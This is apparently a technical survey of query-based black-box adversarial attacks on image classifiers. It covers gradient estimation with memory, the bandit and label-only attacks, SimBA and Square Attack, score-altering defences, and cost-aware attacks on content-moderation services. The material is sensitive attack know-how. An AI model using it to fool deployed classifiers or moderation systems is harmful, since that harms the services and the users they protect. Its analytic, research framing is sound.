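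Reuse therefore helps most when steps are too short. An attacker may well take short steps because the best length depends on the loss's curvature, which is unknown and varies from place to place.

### Longer steps, staler information

In their 2021 convergence analysis, Cheng and colleagues quantified this trade-off for the method that keeps the last estimate, which they call History-PRGF. On a function of smoothness β, the step length that guarantees the most progress along a direction is the slope in that direction divided by β. If the attacker's step is a fraction s of that length, then by their Lemma 3 the old direction's squared alignment with the new gradient is at least (1 − s)² times its squared alignment with the old gradient.

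At s = 1 the guarantee is zero, as in the dome example. At s = 0.1, at least 81% survives, and expected squared alignment rises to at least about 5.3 times q/d, the same factor as for random turning with c = 0.9. But a step a tenth as long as the best one guarantees only 19% of the gain at a given alignment. Since 5.3 × 0.19 is about 1, the two effects cancel. Longer steps move the picture faster but leave the attacker with staler information, so the guaranteed progress is about the same over a wide range of step lengths.

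Theorem 3 of Cheng and colleagues turns this into a convergence guarantee for smooth convex functions. If s is between q/(d − 1) and 1, then after T steps the expected excess over the minimum is at most

(32/q + 2) · 2β(d/q)R² / (T − ⌈d/q⌉ + 1)

where R is again the greatest distance from the minimum to any point at least as good as the start, and ⌈d/q⌉ is d/q rounded up. Without memory, the corresponding bound at the best step length is 2β(d/q)R²/(T + 1). So History-PRGF matches it up to a constant, 3.6 for q = 20, without the attacker having to know β. For strongly convex functions, Theorem 4 guarantees exponential convergence, though with an exponent only a tenth as large as the memoryless method has at its best step length. Cheng and colleagues describe their constants as loose.

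The bound holds only once the number of steps, T, exceeds d/q. For a 299×299 image with 50 random directions per step, that takes 5,365 steps, or more than 270,000 queries, so the theorem does not apply to an attack limited to 10,000 queries. Deep networks also violate the theorem's convexity assumption.

Experiments show the predicted tolerance of short steps. On test functions with 500 dimensions, History-PRGF with steps set to 2% of the best rate did at least about as well as the memoryless method at the best rate, while the memoryless method slowed down greatly with short steps. On a function that curves most near its minimum, History-PRGF was faster than the memoryless method even at the best constant rate. A constant rate has to be small enough for the most sharply curved region, which makes it too small everywhere else.

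Cheng and colleagues also ran targeted attacks on 500 MNIST pictures, with 20 random directions per step. These are the median numbers of queries:

| Learning rate | RGF, no memory | History-PRGF |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 777 | 484 |
| 0.1 | 1,596 | 572 |
| 0.05 | not reported | 704 |

Halving the learning rate roughly doubled the number of queries the memoryless attack needed, but added only 18% for the attack with memory. The medians in the first row correspond to 37 steps of 21 queries each without memory and 22 steps of 22 queries each with it. Since the memoryless attack's query count rose roughly in proportion as the rate fell, a rate of 0.2 was probably still too low for it. Longer steps might have closed some of the gap, but the table has no higher rate. An accelerated variant with memory did no better, at 484, 550 and 726 queries. Cheng and colleagues suggest that the attacks may have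 been too short for acceleration to help.

Training experiments suggest that reusing earlier estimates has a benefit beyond its effect on step length. Meier and colleagues trained a digit classifier with about 1.8 million weights, using either 128 random directions per step or the last estimate and 126 random ones. With plain gradient steps, reusing the last estimate cut the number of steps needed to bring the loss below 0.6 from 727 to 295. With Adam, an optimiser that adapts its step lengths, the number fell from 433 to 182. Each figure is for the best learning rate tried, so a badly chosen rate is not the obvious explanation. Uneven curvature could explain the difference, because a few sharply curved directions limit the step length, while the slope along flatter directions changes little over many steps, so reused estimates can accumulate information about it.

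### Remembering more than one estimate

Reusing only one past direction is fragile. If its measured slope is near zero even once, the estimator gives it almost no weight and loses the information accumulated in it. Meier and colleagues triggered this failure by shuffling the readings among the probes in 20% of the updates. The method with one past direction then learned much more slowly, while the method using only random directions was not harmed because it starts afresh at each step. Probing the last four update directions instead of one restored robustness. The extra directions also helped without shuffling at small learning rates, but not at larger ones, presumably because the older directions were out of date.

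*Self-Guided Evolution Strategies with Historical Estimated Gradients* (Liu, Li and Qian, 2020) keeps the last k gradient estimates and draws each probe either from their span or from the space perpendicular to it. It raises the probability of drawing from the span when probes from there have found better function values on average than the others, and lowers it when they have not.

They prove that this can make the variance of the estimate much smaller if the stored estimates contain nearly all of the gradient. In an attack on a large picture, they contain very little of it. If ten stored estimates held 1% of the gradient's squared length at 299×299, the formula gives a reduction in variance of only about 1%. But that same 1% would give a direction as good as one estimated from nearly 2,700 random probes. The two figures differ because most of the variance comes from correcting the estimate's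 average length, and PGD does not need that correction.

### The bandit method

Ilyas and colleagues had already built an attack around reuse in 2018. They borrowed the framework of bandit optimisation, in which a player chooses an action in each round and learns only the loss of that action. Here the action is a gradient estimate, and its loss is minus its inner product with the true gradient:

ℓ(v) = −⟨g*, v/‖v‖₂⟩

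The lower this loss, the better the alignment. (It is a separate quantity from the classifier's loss L, which the attacker is trying to raise.) The player carries a latent vector v from round to round, and v is the current estimate of the gradient. In the ℓ2 version, v starts at zero, and each round goes as follows:

1. Move the picture a distance h along v, as in PGD, once v is no longer zero.
2. Draw a random direction u with a length of about 1.
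3. Query the classifier's loss at x + σ(v + δu) and x + σ(v − δu), where σ is a short probe length and δ sets how far the two trial estimates differ from v.
4. Subtract the second loss from the first, divide by σδ, and multiply u by the result. This gives the update Δ.
5. Replace v with v + ηΔ, where η is a learning rate.

The rounds continue until the label changes. Each one takes two loss queries, apart from checking the label.

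Suppose g* = (3, 4, 0), v = (1, 0, 0) and u = (0, 1, 0), with δ = 0.1. The trial estimates v + δu and v − δu are (1, 0.1, 0) and (1, −0.1, 0), and their inner products with g* are 3.4 and 2.6. Dividing the difference by δ and multiplying by u gives the update (0, 8, 0). With η = 0.1, v becomes (1, 0.8, 0), and its cosine similarity with g* rises from 0.6 to 0.97.

It is easy to mistake Δ for the gradient estimate, since it comes from finite differences along a random direction. On a 299×299 picture, Δ has a typical alignment of only 0.0019, because it rests on a single direction. Ilyas and colleagues stress that it has no direct relation to Definition 1 and serves only to improve v. (The signs in their pseudocode are inconsistent. It defines Δ as an estimate of the gradient of ℓ and then adds it to v, which would make the alignment worse. The steps above use the sign that raises it.)

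In the example, v's own slope of 3 cancelled out of the difference. This happens whenever L is linear around the picture and the trial estimates are not rescaled, and the published pseudocode does not rescale them. The update is then 2⟨g*, u⟩u, so v is a running sum of ordinary two-sided random-direction estimates. If the gradient stays constant, v has the same alignment after t rounds as an NES estimate from t directions. If the attacker rescales the trial estimates to length one, as the definition of ℓ implies, the difference measures how turning v towards u would change v's alignment, and the updates shrink as v grows.

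For ℓ∞ attacks, Ilyas and colleagues keep every component of v between −1 and 1 and use the exponentiated-gradient rule. It treats (vᵢ + 1)/2 as the probability that the i-th sign is positive, multiplies that probability by exp(ηΔᵢ) and the probability of a negative sign by exp(−ηΔᵢ), and rescales the two so that they add up to 1. Starting from v = 0, this works out to

vᵢ = tanh(η × the sum of all the updates Δᵢ so far)

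where tanh is a function that squeezes any number into the range from −1 to 1. It preserves signs, and the ℓ∞ image step uses only the signs of v, so in a linear region the rule would move the picture exactly as a plain running sum would.

With optional tiling, v and u are defined on a coarse grid of six-pixel squares, and the attacker enlarges them to full size before making a query or updating the image.

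A running sum never discards old estimates, which is a weakness if the gradient keeps turning. If the gradient turned randomly, with a cosine of 0.9 between successive rounds, v's expected alignment at 299×299 would peak at about 0.004 after 12 rounds and fall to about 0.002 by round 100, roughly what one fresh direction provides. In the experiments, however, the latent vector stayed better aligned with the true gradient than the NES estimates did. Either the gradient turned less per round than in the NES runs, or part of it persisted throughout the attack. The cosine between gradients many steps apart would distinguish these cases, but the cosine between successive gradients cannot.

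### Results of the bandit attack

Ilyas and colleagues compared NES with two versions of the bandit attack on 10,000 ImageNet images, allowing at most 10,000 queries per image. One version used only memory, and the other added tiling. They tuned all three attacks by grid search on Inception-v3. The average query counts include only successful attacks.

| Attack on Inception-v3 | ℓ∞: average queries, failures | ℓ2: average queries, failures |
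|---|---|---|
| NES | 1,735, 22.2% | 2,938, 34.4% |
| Bandit, memory only | 1,781, 11.6% | 2,690, 30.4% |
| Bandit, memory and tiling | 1,117, 4.6% | 1,858, 15.5% |

With both priors, the attack failed 4.8 times less often than NES under ℓ∞ and 2.2 times less often under ℓ2. On the pictures that NES had fooled, it needed 703 queries instead of 1,735 under ℓ∞, and 999 instead of 2,938 under ℓ2. (The paper's discussion claims six and three times fewer failures and a fivefold saving in queries under ℓ2, which is more than its own table supports.)

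Most of this improvement came from tiling. If each failed attack counts as 10,000 queries, memory alone reduced the average number of queries by 23% under ℓ∞, from about 3,570 to 2,730, but by only 8% under ℓ2. Adding tiling then cut the remaining queries by 44% under ℓ∞ and 36% under ℓ2.

Even the 23% is not purely an effect of memory, because the bandit attack also took 50 times as many steps from the same number of queries. It updated the image after every two queries, while NES used 100 for each ℓ∞ step, and both used a step size of 0.01. A fairer test of memory would compare the bandit attack with a memoryless attack that has equally small batches and a step size tuned for them.

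The version with both priors also did well on ResNet-50 without retuning. Under ℓ∞, the failure rate fell from 10.4% to 3.4% and average queries from 1,397 to 722. Under ℓ2, average queries fell from 2,193 to 993, but the failure rate barely changed, from 10.1% to 9.7%.

On VGG16, the bandit attack clearly outperformed NES only under ℓ∞, where it used fewer queries (370 against 764) and failed less often (8.4% against 10.5%). Under ℓ2, its successful attacks took fewer queries (594 against 1,244), but it failed on more images (17.2% against 11.6%). If each failure counts as 10,000 queries, the bandit attack averages roughly 2,210 queries and NES roughly 2,260, a difference of about 2%. Ilyas and colleagues nevertheless write that their method consistently outperforms NES.

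The reversal could have occurred because the parameters were tuned on a different network, because tiling excludes fine detail, or because the latent vector had settled on an outdated direction. Results for memory alone on VGG16 would help distinguish these explanations, but the paper reports memory-only results just for Inception-v3.

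## What happens when the returned values are inexact?

The alignment figures so far assume exact loss values. Real services round their scores, some add noise on purpose, and some return only a label. Even tiny errors can matter, because a finite difference divides them by the short distance between two inputs.

### How long should a probe be?

Let μ be the probe length, meaning the distance from the current picture to the probed point, and suppose each returned loss value may be wrong by up to s. A one-sided slope measurement then has two sources of error:

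- Curvature: on a loss of smoothness β, the loss departs from a straight line by at most βμ²/2 over the length of the probe. Dividing by μ leaves a slope error of up to βμ/2.
- Value error: the two loss values can be wrong in opposite directions, so their difference can be off by 2s and the slope by 2s/μ.

Lengthening the probe increases the first error and reduces the second. Their sum, βμ/2 + 2s/μ, is smallest when the two are equal, which gives

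μ = 2√(s/β), with a total error of 2√(sβ)

Berahas, Cao and colleagues (2019), in *A Theoretical and Empirical Comparison of Gradient Approximations in Derivative-Free Optimization*, derive this length for bounded errors, random or not. With β = 10 and s = 0.00001, the best probe length is 0.002 and the slope error is at most 0.02. A probe ten times longer or shorter raises that limit to about 0.1.

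An error of 0.02 is large compared with what the attacker is trying to measure. The slope along a random unit direction is typically about ‖g*‖₂/√d, which for a gradient of length 5 on a 299×299 picture is only 0.0097. To keep the worst-case error below this, the attacker needs

s < ‖g*‖₂² / (4βd)

In the example, the loss values must be accurate to about 0.000002. On an MNIST picture with the same gradient length and curvature, an accuracy of 0.0008 would be enough, because the tolerable error is proportional to 1/d.

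Much larger errors are tolerable along a good prior direction because the slope is steeper there. If the direction has an alignment of α, the limit on s is α²d times as high as for a random direction, or about 2,700 times as high at α = 0.1. This factor is also the number of random probes that the direction replaces.

The formula is pessimistic in using β, the sharpest curvature in any direction, because a random direction has roughly the average curvature. If the loss curves sharply in only a few directions, random probes can be longer than 2√(s/β).

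Two-sided differences also permit longer probes because the curvature errors on the two sides cancel, leaving an error that depends on how fast the curvature changes. If that rate is at most M, the slope error is at most Mμ²/6 + s/μ, which is smallest at μ = (3s/M)^(1/3). The tolerable value error then shrinks as d^(−3/4) instead of 1/d. With M = 10 in the example, the tolerable error is about 0.0003, over a hundred times the one-sided limit. This fits Hayes's finding that one-sided SPSA mostly failed at the longest probe length while two-sided attacks did not.

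Errors in the returned values matter most where the gradient is small. Berahas and colleagues show that an estimate's relative error may exceed a chosen limit once the gradient's length falls below a threshold proportional to √(dβs), and an optimiser may then stall. An attack can face this problem at its first step, because cross-entropy is nearly flat where the classifier is confident. With two labels, raising the correct label's probability from 0.9 to 0.999 shrinks the loss gradient by a factor of 100 if the gradient of the log-odds stays the same.

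Berahas and colleagues also conclude that random directions offer no advantage over coordinate-wise differences, because comparable accuracy requires at least about d random directions. They require a small relative error, which is a stricter standard than an attack needs.

### Noise, averaging and rounding

Random errors reduce alignment gradually. Suppose each measured slope has an independent error with mean zero and standard deviation τ. The errors make the estimate longer but on average add nothing along the gradient. When q is far below d, the squared alignment is about

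γ² ≈ (q/d) / (1 + N), where N = dτ²/‖g*‖₂²

N is the variance of the noise divided by the average squared slope. When N is 1, the noise is as large as the typical slope, and the attacker needs twice as many directions as it would without noise to get the same alignment. When N is 9, the attacker needs ten times as many.

An obvious remedy is to repeat each measurement r times and average the answers. Averaging divides N by r, but it also means that Q measurements cover only Q/r directions. The squared alignment becomes

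(Q/d) / (r + N)

which is largest at r = 1. New directions are therefore always a better use of queries than repeats. With N = 9, measuring each direction ten times gives only about half the squared alignment that the same queries would give on fresh directions. Repeats are more useful in random search, where the attacker must decide from a single comparison whether to keep a change.

Repeating a query doesn't reduce rounding error, because it returns the same rounded value. Suppose a service reports probabilities to two decimal places and the correct label's probability is about 0.9. With the gradient from the example, a random probe of length 0.01 typically changes that probability by 0.00009. Unless the starting value is very close to a rounding threshold, almost every probe returns the same figure, and the measured slope is zero. A probe of length 1 changes the probability by about 0.009,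 so many more probes cross a threshold.

Some services also round the input. An ordinary digital picture has 256 levels per colour value, so the smallest probe that changes every value of a 299×299 picture has length about 2.

### Lower bounds with noisy values

Alabdulkareem and Honorio (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Lower Bounds for Zero-Order Stochastic Gradient Estimation*, study how accurately any method can estimate a gradient from T function values whose noise has zero mean and bounded variance. They show that every method's expected ℓ1 error (the sum of the absolute errors in all d components) is at least a constant times √(d/T) on the worst function in a class.

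Alabdulkareem and Honorio compare the lower bound with the error from repeating and averaging coordinate-wise two-sided differences. The error is proportional to d^(3/2)/√T when the function's third and higher derivatives are zero, and to d^(4/3)/T^(1/3) otherwise. The first rate is d times the lower bound, so they infer that there is room for better estimators.

Part of that gap arises because a coordinate-wise probe wastes most of the permitted change when the limit applies to each pixel separately. A pattern that moves every pixel up or down gives information about all d components at once. On a linear function, using at least d mutually orthogonal patterns of this kind reduces the ℓ1 error by a factor of √d.

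The lower bound is not very informative about an attack that makes 100 queries per estimate. On the functions in the proof, the gradient's ℓ1 norm stays bounded as d grows, so even an estimate of all zeros has a bounded error. The √(d/T) rate can therefore apply only when T is at least some fixed fraction of d. An ℓ1 error also penalises an estimate for having the wrong length, which doesn't affect PGD.

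Duchi, Jordan and colleagues (2013), in *Optimal rates for zero-order convex optimization*, prove limits on a different quantity: how far the final point's value is above the minimum of a convex function. They distinguish two kinds of noisy access:

- In paired access, the algorithm gets two values affected by the same random draw, so subtracting one from the other removes much of the noise. The best guaranteed gap after k pairs is proportional to √(d/k).
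- In single-value access, every value has a fresh random draw, and the gap is at least proportional to d/√k in the worst case.

To reach a gap of size e, an algorithm therefore needs about d/e² pairs or at least about d²/e² single values. A defence that draws new noise for every query puts the attacker in the harder, single-value case. But the proof of the d/√k bound uses nonlinear functions. For linear functions, single values also give a rate of √(d/k), up to logarithmic factors, so an attacker may avoid most of the extra queries where the loss is nearly linear.

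With fewer than d pairs, the paired bound stays at GR/24, so no algorithm can guarantee a smaller gap. Here R is the radius of the search region and G is an upper limit on the gradient's typical length. A 10,000-query attack on ImageNet uses fewer than d pairs. It can still succeed, because the attacker only has to change the label and the network may not be the worst case.

### Defences that alter the scores

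Some defenders disturb the returned scores deliberately. A recent example is the defence in *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion*. It leaves the classifier unchanged and replaces only the probabilities it returns. The attacker's loss is the highest probability minus the second highest. For each query, the defence does the following:

1. It calculates the model's true scores and their gradients with respect to the pixels.
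2. It works out how the attacker's loss would have to depend on the scores for its gradient to point away from the true one.
3. It searches for probabilities that come close to producing this dependence, with a limit of 0.5 on the summed changes. On ImageNet it adjusts only 20 of the 1,000 probabilities, to save time.
4. If the top label has changed, it restores the original one.

The defence adds no randomness, so an attacker cannot remove its effect by repeating queries.

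The experiments used 1,000 pictures from each dataset and allowed 1,000 queries per picture. This table gives the success rates of the bandit attack and SignHunter on a CIFAR10 network. The figures for rival defences come from the same experiments.

| Defence | Accuracy lost | Bandit, ℓ2 | Bandit, ℓ∞ | SignHunter, ℓ∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 82.7% | 98.0% | 99.0% |
| Noise added to the input | 1% | 11.6% | 41.5% | 66.5% |
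| Noise added to the scores | 0.6% | 12.5% | 47.7% | 38.8% |
| Random scaling of the scores | 0% | 4.2% | 25.1% | 21.1% |
| Local reversal of the loss's slope (AAA) | 0.1% | 3.3% | 38.1% | 32.1% |
| Gradient confusion | 0% | 0.9% | 28.1% | 14.5% |

Gradient confusion was not the best defence in every test. On an ImageNet transformer, SignHunter succeeded on 21.4% of images when the defence was gradient confusion and 15.1% when it was AAA.

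The defence doesn't reduce accuracy, because it always keeps the top label, but it makes the probabilities less trustworthy. On ImageNet, the total absolute change in the probabilities averaged 0.58, about twice as much as with AAA or with noise added to the scores. An average of 29 percentage points of probability therefore moved between labels. The 0.58 average exceeds the stated limit of 0.5, perhaps because the defence rescales the probabilities after the search. Inference takes about 15% longer with the defence.

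It is unclear why the defence works so well. The paper's convergence argument assumes that the exposed gradient points more than 90° away from the true one, but the reported angles range from 24.5° to 84.4° on ten ImageNet images, with many near 50°, and average 25° to 28° on ten CIFAR10 images. Following a gradient that is off by 50° multiplies squared alignment by cos²(50°), or 0.41, so an attacker would need about 2.4 times as many directions. At 28°, the attacker would need only about 1.3 times as many.

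These modest factors do not explain why the defence cut the success rate of Square Attack, a random search, from 87.8% to 4.2% on CIFAR10 under ℓ2. The few successes took 21 queries on average, compared with 466 without the defence, which suggests that the search made little progress after the first few attempts. This may be because the defence solves a separate optimisation problem for every input, so the returned scores may jump between neighbouring pictures. Those jumps would act as errors in the returned values, and the effect of such errors grows as probes get shorter.

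The paper tests two adaptive attacks, both built on Square Attack, against the ImageNet transformer. One averages ten answers to each query and succeeded on 24.0% of pictures, while the other reverses direction when progress stalls and succeeded on 30.1%. The highest corresponding rates were 36.2% against random scaling and 40.5% against AAA. However, neither attack was designed for this defence, and averaging only wastes queries because the defence gives the same answer each time a query is repeated.

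An attacker who uses only the labels would be a greater threat. The defence never changes the top label, so this attacker would get exactly the same answers as from the undefended model. The same holds for any defence that alters scores but preserves every label.

### Getting a direction from labels alone

A service that returns only the winning label rounds its output as coarsely as possible. Far from a decision boundary, all nearby pictures get the same label, and probing gives no information. At the boundary, the label shows which side of it each probe lands on. Attacks such as HopSkipJump exploit this as follows:

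1. Start with any misclassified picture and repeatedly halve the line between it and the original, keeping the half whose ends have different labels. Ten halvings locate a boundary point to within a thousandth of the line.
2. Probe a short distance from the boundary point along random directions u₁, …, u_q.
3. Add uᵢ if the label there is wrong, and subtract it if the label is correct.

The sum estimates the gradient of the margin, which is the highest wrong-label score minus the correct label's score. The margin is zero at the boundary, so its sign at a nearby probe matches the sign of its slope toward that probe. For example, if the margin's gradient is (5, 12, 0), probes along the first two axes both return a plus sign. The estimate then points along (1, 1, 0) and has an alignment of 0.92 with the gradient, while exact slopes would give 1.

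The starting point must be very close to the boundary. A random probe of length 1 on a 299×299 picture typically moves only about 0.002 towards or away from the boundary, so if the starting point is much further away than that, nearly all the probes return the same label.

Ma and colleagues derive the expected squared alignment of sign-only estimates from q orthogonal directions:

E[γ²] = (1/d)(2(q − 1)/π + 1)

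For large q, this is 2/π, or 64%, of the q/d that exact slopes provide, which agrees with *QEBA*'s formula. With label-only access, finding the boundary again after each step adds more queries than this reduction does.

### Ray search with substitute models

Ma and colleagues apply this idea to ray search, in which the attacker looks for the direction with the shortest distance from the original picture to a misclassified one. Let r(θ) be the distance to the nearest misclassified picture along direction θ. Measuring r(θ) takes a binary search, but comparing it with the distance along a slightly different direction takes one query. The attacker moves a distance r(θ) from the original picture along the new direction and checks the label. If the label is still correct, the boundary is further away in that direction. Otherwise it is nearer.

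A substitute model's gradient can serve as one of the probed directions. Prior-Sign-OPT uses only the sign of the directional derivative along each direction, so it gives the substitute's gradient the same weight as each random direction. Even if the substitute's gradient points exactly along the true gradient, the estimate's expected alignment with the true gradient is only 1/√q, where q is the number of probed directions.

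Prior-OPT instead uses extra binary searches to measure the slope along each substitute direction and along the combined random estimate. With s substitute directions whose alignments are α₁, …, α_s, the expected squared alignment is

E[γ²] = Σαᵢ² + (1 − Σαᵢ²)(2(q − s − 1)/π + 1)/(d − s)

The next table applies these formulas to a 299×299 picture with one substitute and 200 directions in all.

| Substitute's alignment α | Random signs only | Prior-Sign-OPT | Prior-OPT |
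|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.022 | 0.022 | 0.024 |
| 0.05 | 0.022 | 0.025 | 0.054 |
| 0.5 | 0.022 | 0.054 | 0.50 |

In untargeted attacks on Inception-v4, the average ℓ2 perturbation after 2,000 queries was 48.2 with random signs only (Sign-OPT), 42.4 with Prior-Sign-OPT and 18.1 with Prior-OPT. Adding a second substitute model reduced Prior-OPT's average to 13.4.

The choice of substitute mattered a lot. Against a Swin Transformer, using ResNet-50 as the only substitute barely improved the result after 10,000 queries, from 9.9 to 9.6. Adding ConViT, also a transformer, reduced it to 4.9, and using five substitutes reduced it to 2.6. Against ViT, another transformer, Prior-OPT with ResNet-50 alone ended up worse than Sign-OPT (5.2 vs. 4.6).

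In targeted attacks, Prior-OPT did better below 5,000 queries and Prior-Sign-OPT did better after that. The probe-length trade-off may be part of the reason. A binary search finds r(θ) only to limited precision, and dividing the difference between two such values by a short probe length magnifies the error. Ma and colleagues limit the length of their estimates because finite differences sometimes make them very large. Prior-Sign-OPT avoids the division because it uses only the sign of each difference.

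### When some queries cost more than others

A query count weights all queries equally. Salmani, Abdollahpoorrostam and Moosavi-Dezfooli (2025), in *Rewriting the Budget*, consider services such as content moderation, where a flagged upload can lead to a suspended account. They assign a cost of c* to each query that still receives the original label, and a cost of 1 to every other query. Label-only attacks have a high total cost in this setting because about half of their queries incur the higher cost, c*.

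Avoiding costly queries can also require too many cheap ones. Salmani and colleagues report that an earlier "stealthy" version of HopSkipJump made around a million cheap queries for every hundred costly ones. In their example of a site that allows 2,400 posts a day, those cheap queries would use up about 400 accounts, while the costly ones would use up only about ten.

Their framework changes both parts of a label-only attack. When searching for the boundary, it tests a point 1/(c* + 1) of the way from the lower-cost end of the interval instead of the midpoint. For c* = 9, that is a tenth of the way, so most tests are low-cost, although each one usually rules out less of the interval. For c* = 1,000, ordinary binary search had about 2.5 times the query cost.

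To estimate the gradient, the framework moves the centre of the probes away from the boundary into the cheap region. Most answers are then cheap, and the rare costly ones carry more information. If a fraction p of the answers are cheap, the best weights are 1 − p for a cheap answer and p for a costly one. With 90% cheap answers, each costly answer counts nine times as much as a cheap one.

Salmani and colleagues choose the shift that maximises an approximation to the expected cosine between the estimate and the true gradient for a fixed total cost, assuming that the margin is linear near the boundary. In high dimensions with c* = 1,000, this shift makes only about one probe in 250 costly. Each probe then contributes about an eighteenth as much squared alignment as at the boundary but costs, on average, a hundredth as much, so the same total cost provides 5.5 times as much squared alignment.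 At c* = 2, the gain is only about 5%.

The experiments on 500 ImageNet pictures show a similar pattern. At c* = 1,000 and a total cost of 250,000, the two changes together reduced HopSkipJump's median ℓ2 perturbation from 23.7 to 12.3 on one network and from 22.5 to 10.7 on another. Across three gradient-based attacks with c* at 100 or 1,000, the new gradient estimate alone reduced the median by 27% to 50%. At c* = 2, improvements were mostly small, and one attack became slightly worse on one network.

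The best shift also depends on the angle between the margin's gradient and the line from the original picture to the boundary point. The attacker cannot observe this angle, so Salmani and colleagues assume that it shrinks at a preset rate as the attack proceeds. That rate is an extra setting that may need tuning for each attack.

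## Does better alignment produce more successful attacks?

Better alignment usually helps when the rest of the attack stays the same. It less reliably predicts which of two different attacks will succeed more often, and on some models even an attack that uses the exact gradient does worse than random search.

### Alignment measured during attacks

The single-step experiment with a chosen share of correct signs tests the premise most directly, because only the accuracy of the estimate varied. Real attacks take many steps, however, and two studies measured alignment during such attacks.

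Ilyas and colleagues ran NES and their bandit attack, and plotted the correlation between the current gradient estimate and the true gradient during each attack. They also plotted the classifier's loss and the average number of queries per success at each success rate. They report that their methods beat NES on every measure, under both ℓ∞ and ℓ2, so the ranking by alignment matched the ranking by queries.

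The bandit attack also takes many more steps for the same number of queries, so this match does not show that alignment caused the savings. The two attacks also produce different images along the way, so the methods were estimating different gradients.

In 2019, Cheng and colleagues avoided the second problem. They attacked Inception-v3 with P-RGF, which biases its probes towards a substitute model's gradient, and set the weight λ adaptively at each step. They also calculated estimates with fixed values of λ at the images along this attack's path. A well-chosen fixed weight gave a higher average cosine than either ordinary RGF or the substitute's gradient alone, and the adaptive weight gave a higher average than any fixed weight.

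In complete attacks on the same network, the adaptive weight also had the highest success rate and used the fewest queries. A fixed weight of 0.5 used fewer queries than RGF but succeeded less often, so no ranking by alignment could have matched the rankings by both success rate and query count.

The agreement is weaker between different kinds of attack. Cheng and colleagues also tested the memory-only bandit attack under ℓ2. It succeeded on 92.4% of pictures on Inception-v3, 94.0% on VGG-16 and 96.2% on ResNet-50, less often than NES on every network. If each failure counts as 10,000 queries, it used 5% more queries than NES on Inception-v3 and 27% more on ResNet-50, but 4% fewer on VGG-16. The alignment curves of Ilyas and colleagues would have predicted an advantage on all three. Those curves may not apply here, because the perturbation limit was about four times the value that Ilyas and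 colleagues call typical, and nobody measured the bandit attack's alignment under it. (The version with tiling did use fewer queries than NES on every network.)

### Why the rankings can differ

Alignment measures how closely the estimated direction matches the gradient's, but not how far the attack moves along it. Where the loss is linear, a step of length 2 with an alignment of 0.02 raises the loss twice as much as a step of length 0.5 with an alignment of 0.04.

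Alignment at each step also does not measure whether the errors cancel over many steps. The bandit attack's errors partly carry over from one round to the next, so its advantage over NES can be smaller than a plot of alignment per step suggests.

Two directions with the same alignment can increase the loss by different amounts if the loss curves differently along them. Suppose the gradient has length 5 and both directions have an alignment of 0.1, so the slope along each is 0.5. If the loss has a constant second derivative of −10 along the first direction and −1 along the second, the best step increases the loss by 0.0125 along the first and 0.125 along the second.

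The gradient can also point mostly in a different direction from the nearest error. Suppose the correct label has a score of 5, label B has 4 and label C has 1. Moving along the first axis raises B's score by 1 per unit of distance, and moving along the second raises C's by 8. C's score matches the correct label's at a distance of 0.5 along the second axis, while B's matches it at a distance of 1 along the first, so the nearest error is along the second axis. But the cross-entropy gradient weights each label by its current probability, and B's probability is about 20 times C's, so the gradient has an alignment of 0.93 with the first axis and only 0.37 with the second.

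With a perturbation limit of 0.6, one full step along the exact gradient fails in this example, while a step along the second axis succeeds. PGD with several smaller steps might still succeed, because the gradient turns towards C as C becomes more probable.

Averaging query counts over successful attacks alone can also reverse a ranking. In the ℓ∞ tests of Ilyas and colleagues, the memory-only bandit attack looks slightly slower than NES when each attack is averaged over its own successes. But on the images where NES succeeded, the bandit attack averaged 1,214 queries and NES averaged 1,735.

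### SimBA

Guo, Gardner and colleagues (2019), in *Simple Black-box Adversarial Attacks*, proposed an attack that never calculates a gradient estimate. They reasoned that if a decision boundary is close, the attacker need not be careful about the direction of approach. Their attack, SimBA, uses a set of orthonormal directions, which are either single pixel values or low-frequency cosine patterns, and a fixed step size of 0.2:

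1. Pick a random direction that the attack has not tried yet.
2. Add 0.2 times that direction to the picture and query the model. If the correct label's probability falls, keep the change.
3. Otherwise, subtract the same amount from the picture instead and query again. Keep this change if the probability falls.
4. If neither change lowers the probability, leave the picture as it was.

Suppose the gradient is g* = (3, 4, 0) and the directions are the three axes. SimBA keeps the first change it tries along each of the first two axes and rejects both changes along the third, where the loss is flat. After four queries, the picture has moved by (0.2, 0.2, 0), which has an alignment of 0.99 with the gradient.

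On ResNet-50, SimBA succeeded on 98.6% of images with an average of 1,665 queries and an average ℓ2 perturbation of 3.98. With cosine patterns, it succeeded on 97.8% with 1,283 queries and a perturbation of 3.06. The bandit attack with both priors succeeded on 80.5% with 5,251 queries, and NES succeeded on 85.4% with 28,174.

The attacks in these comparisons did not have equal limits. SimBA could run for 10,000 iterations, or up to 20,000 queries, while Guo and colleagues ran the rival attacks with default settings. Those settings were probably poor for NES, because it averaged only 2,193 queries on ResNet-50 when Ilyas and colleagues used settings tuned on another ImageNet network.

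### Square Attack

SimBA can't undo an accepted change, because every later direction is orthogonal to it. Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2019), in *Square Attack*, use a random search that can overwrite earlier changes. Under an ℓ∞ limit, it works like this:

1. Add vertical stripes one pixel wide, moving each stripe's colour values up or down by ε at random.
2. Pick a random square. In each colour channel, set all of its values to ε above or ε below the original picture, choosing between the two at random.
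3. Query the model. Keep the change if it reduces the gap between the correct label's score and the highest other score, and otherwise undo it.
4. Repeat from step 2 until the label changes, using smaller squares as the attack proceeds.

The first squares cover 5% of the image. The ℓ2 version moves part of the perturbation from one square to another, so the perturbation's total length stays close to the limit.

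### Results under equal limits

Andriushchenko and colleagues compared several attacks on 1,000 ImageNet pictures, allowing at most 10,000 queries per picture and a perturbation of 0.05 under ℓ∞ or 5 under ℓ2. The table gives each attack's failure rate and its average number of queries per success.

| Attack and norm | Inception-v3 | ResNet-50 | VGG-16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bandit, ℓ∞ | 3.4%, 957 | 1.4%, 727 | 2.0%, 394 |
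| SignHunter, ℓ∞ | 1.0%, 471 | 0.1%, 129 | 0.3%, 95 |
| Square Attack, ℓ∞ | 0.3%, 197 | 0.0%, 73 | 0.0%, 31 |
| Bandit, ℓ2 | 9.8%, 1,486 | 6.8%, 939 | 10.2%, 511 |
| SimBA with cosine patterns, ℓ2 | 35.5%, 651 | 12.7%, 582 | 7.9%, 452 |
| Square Attack, ℓ2 | 7.1%, 1,100 | 0.7%, 616 | 0.8%, 377 |

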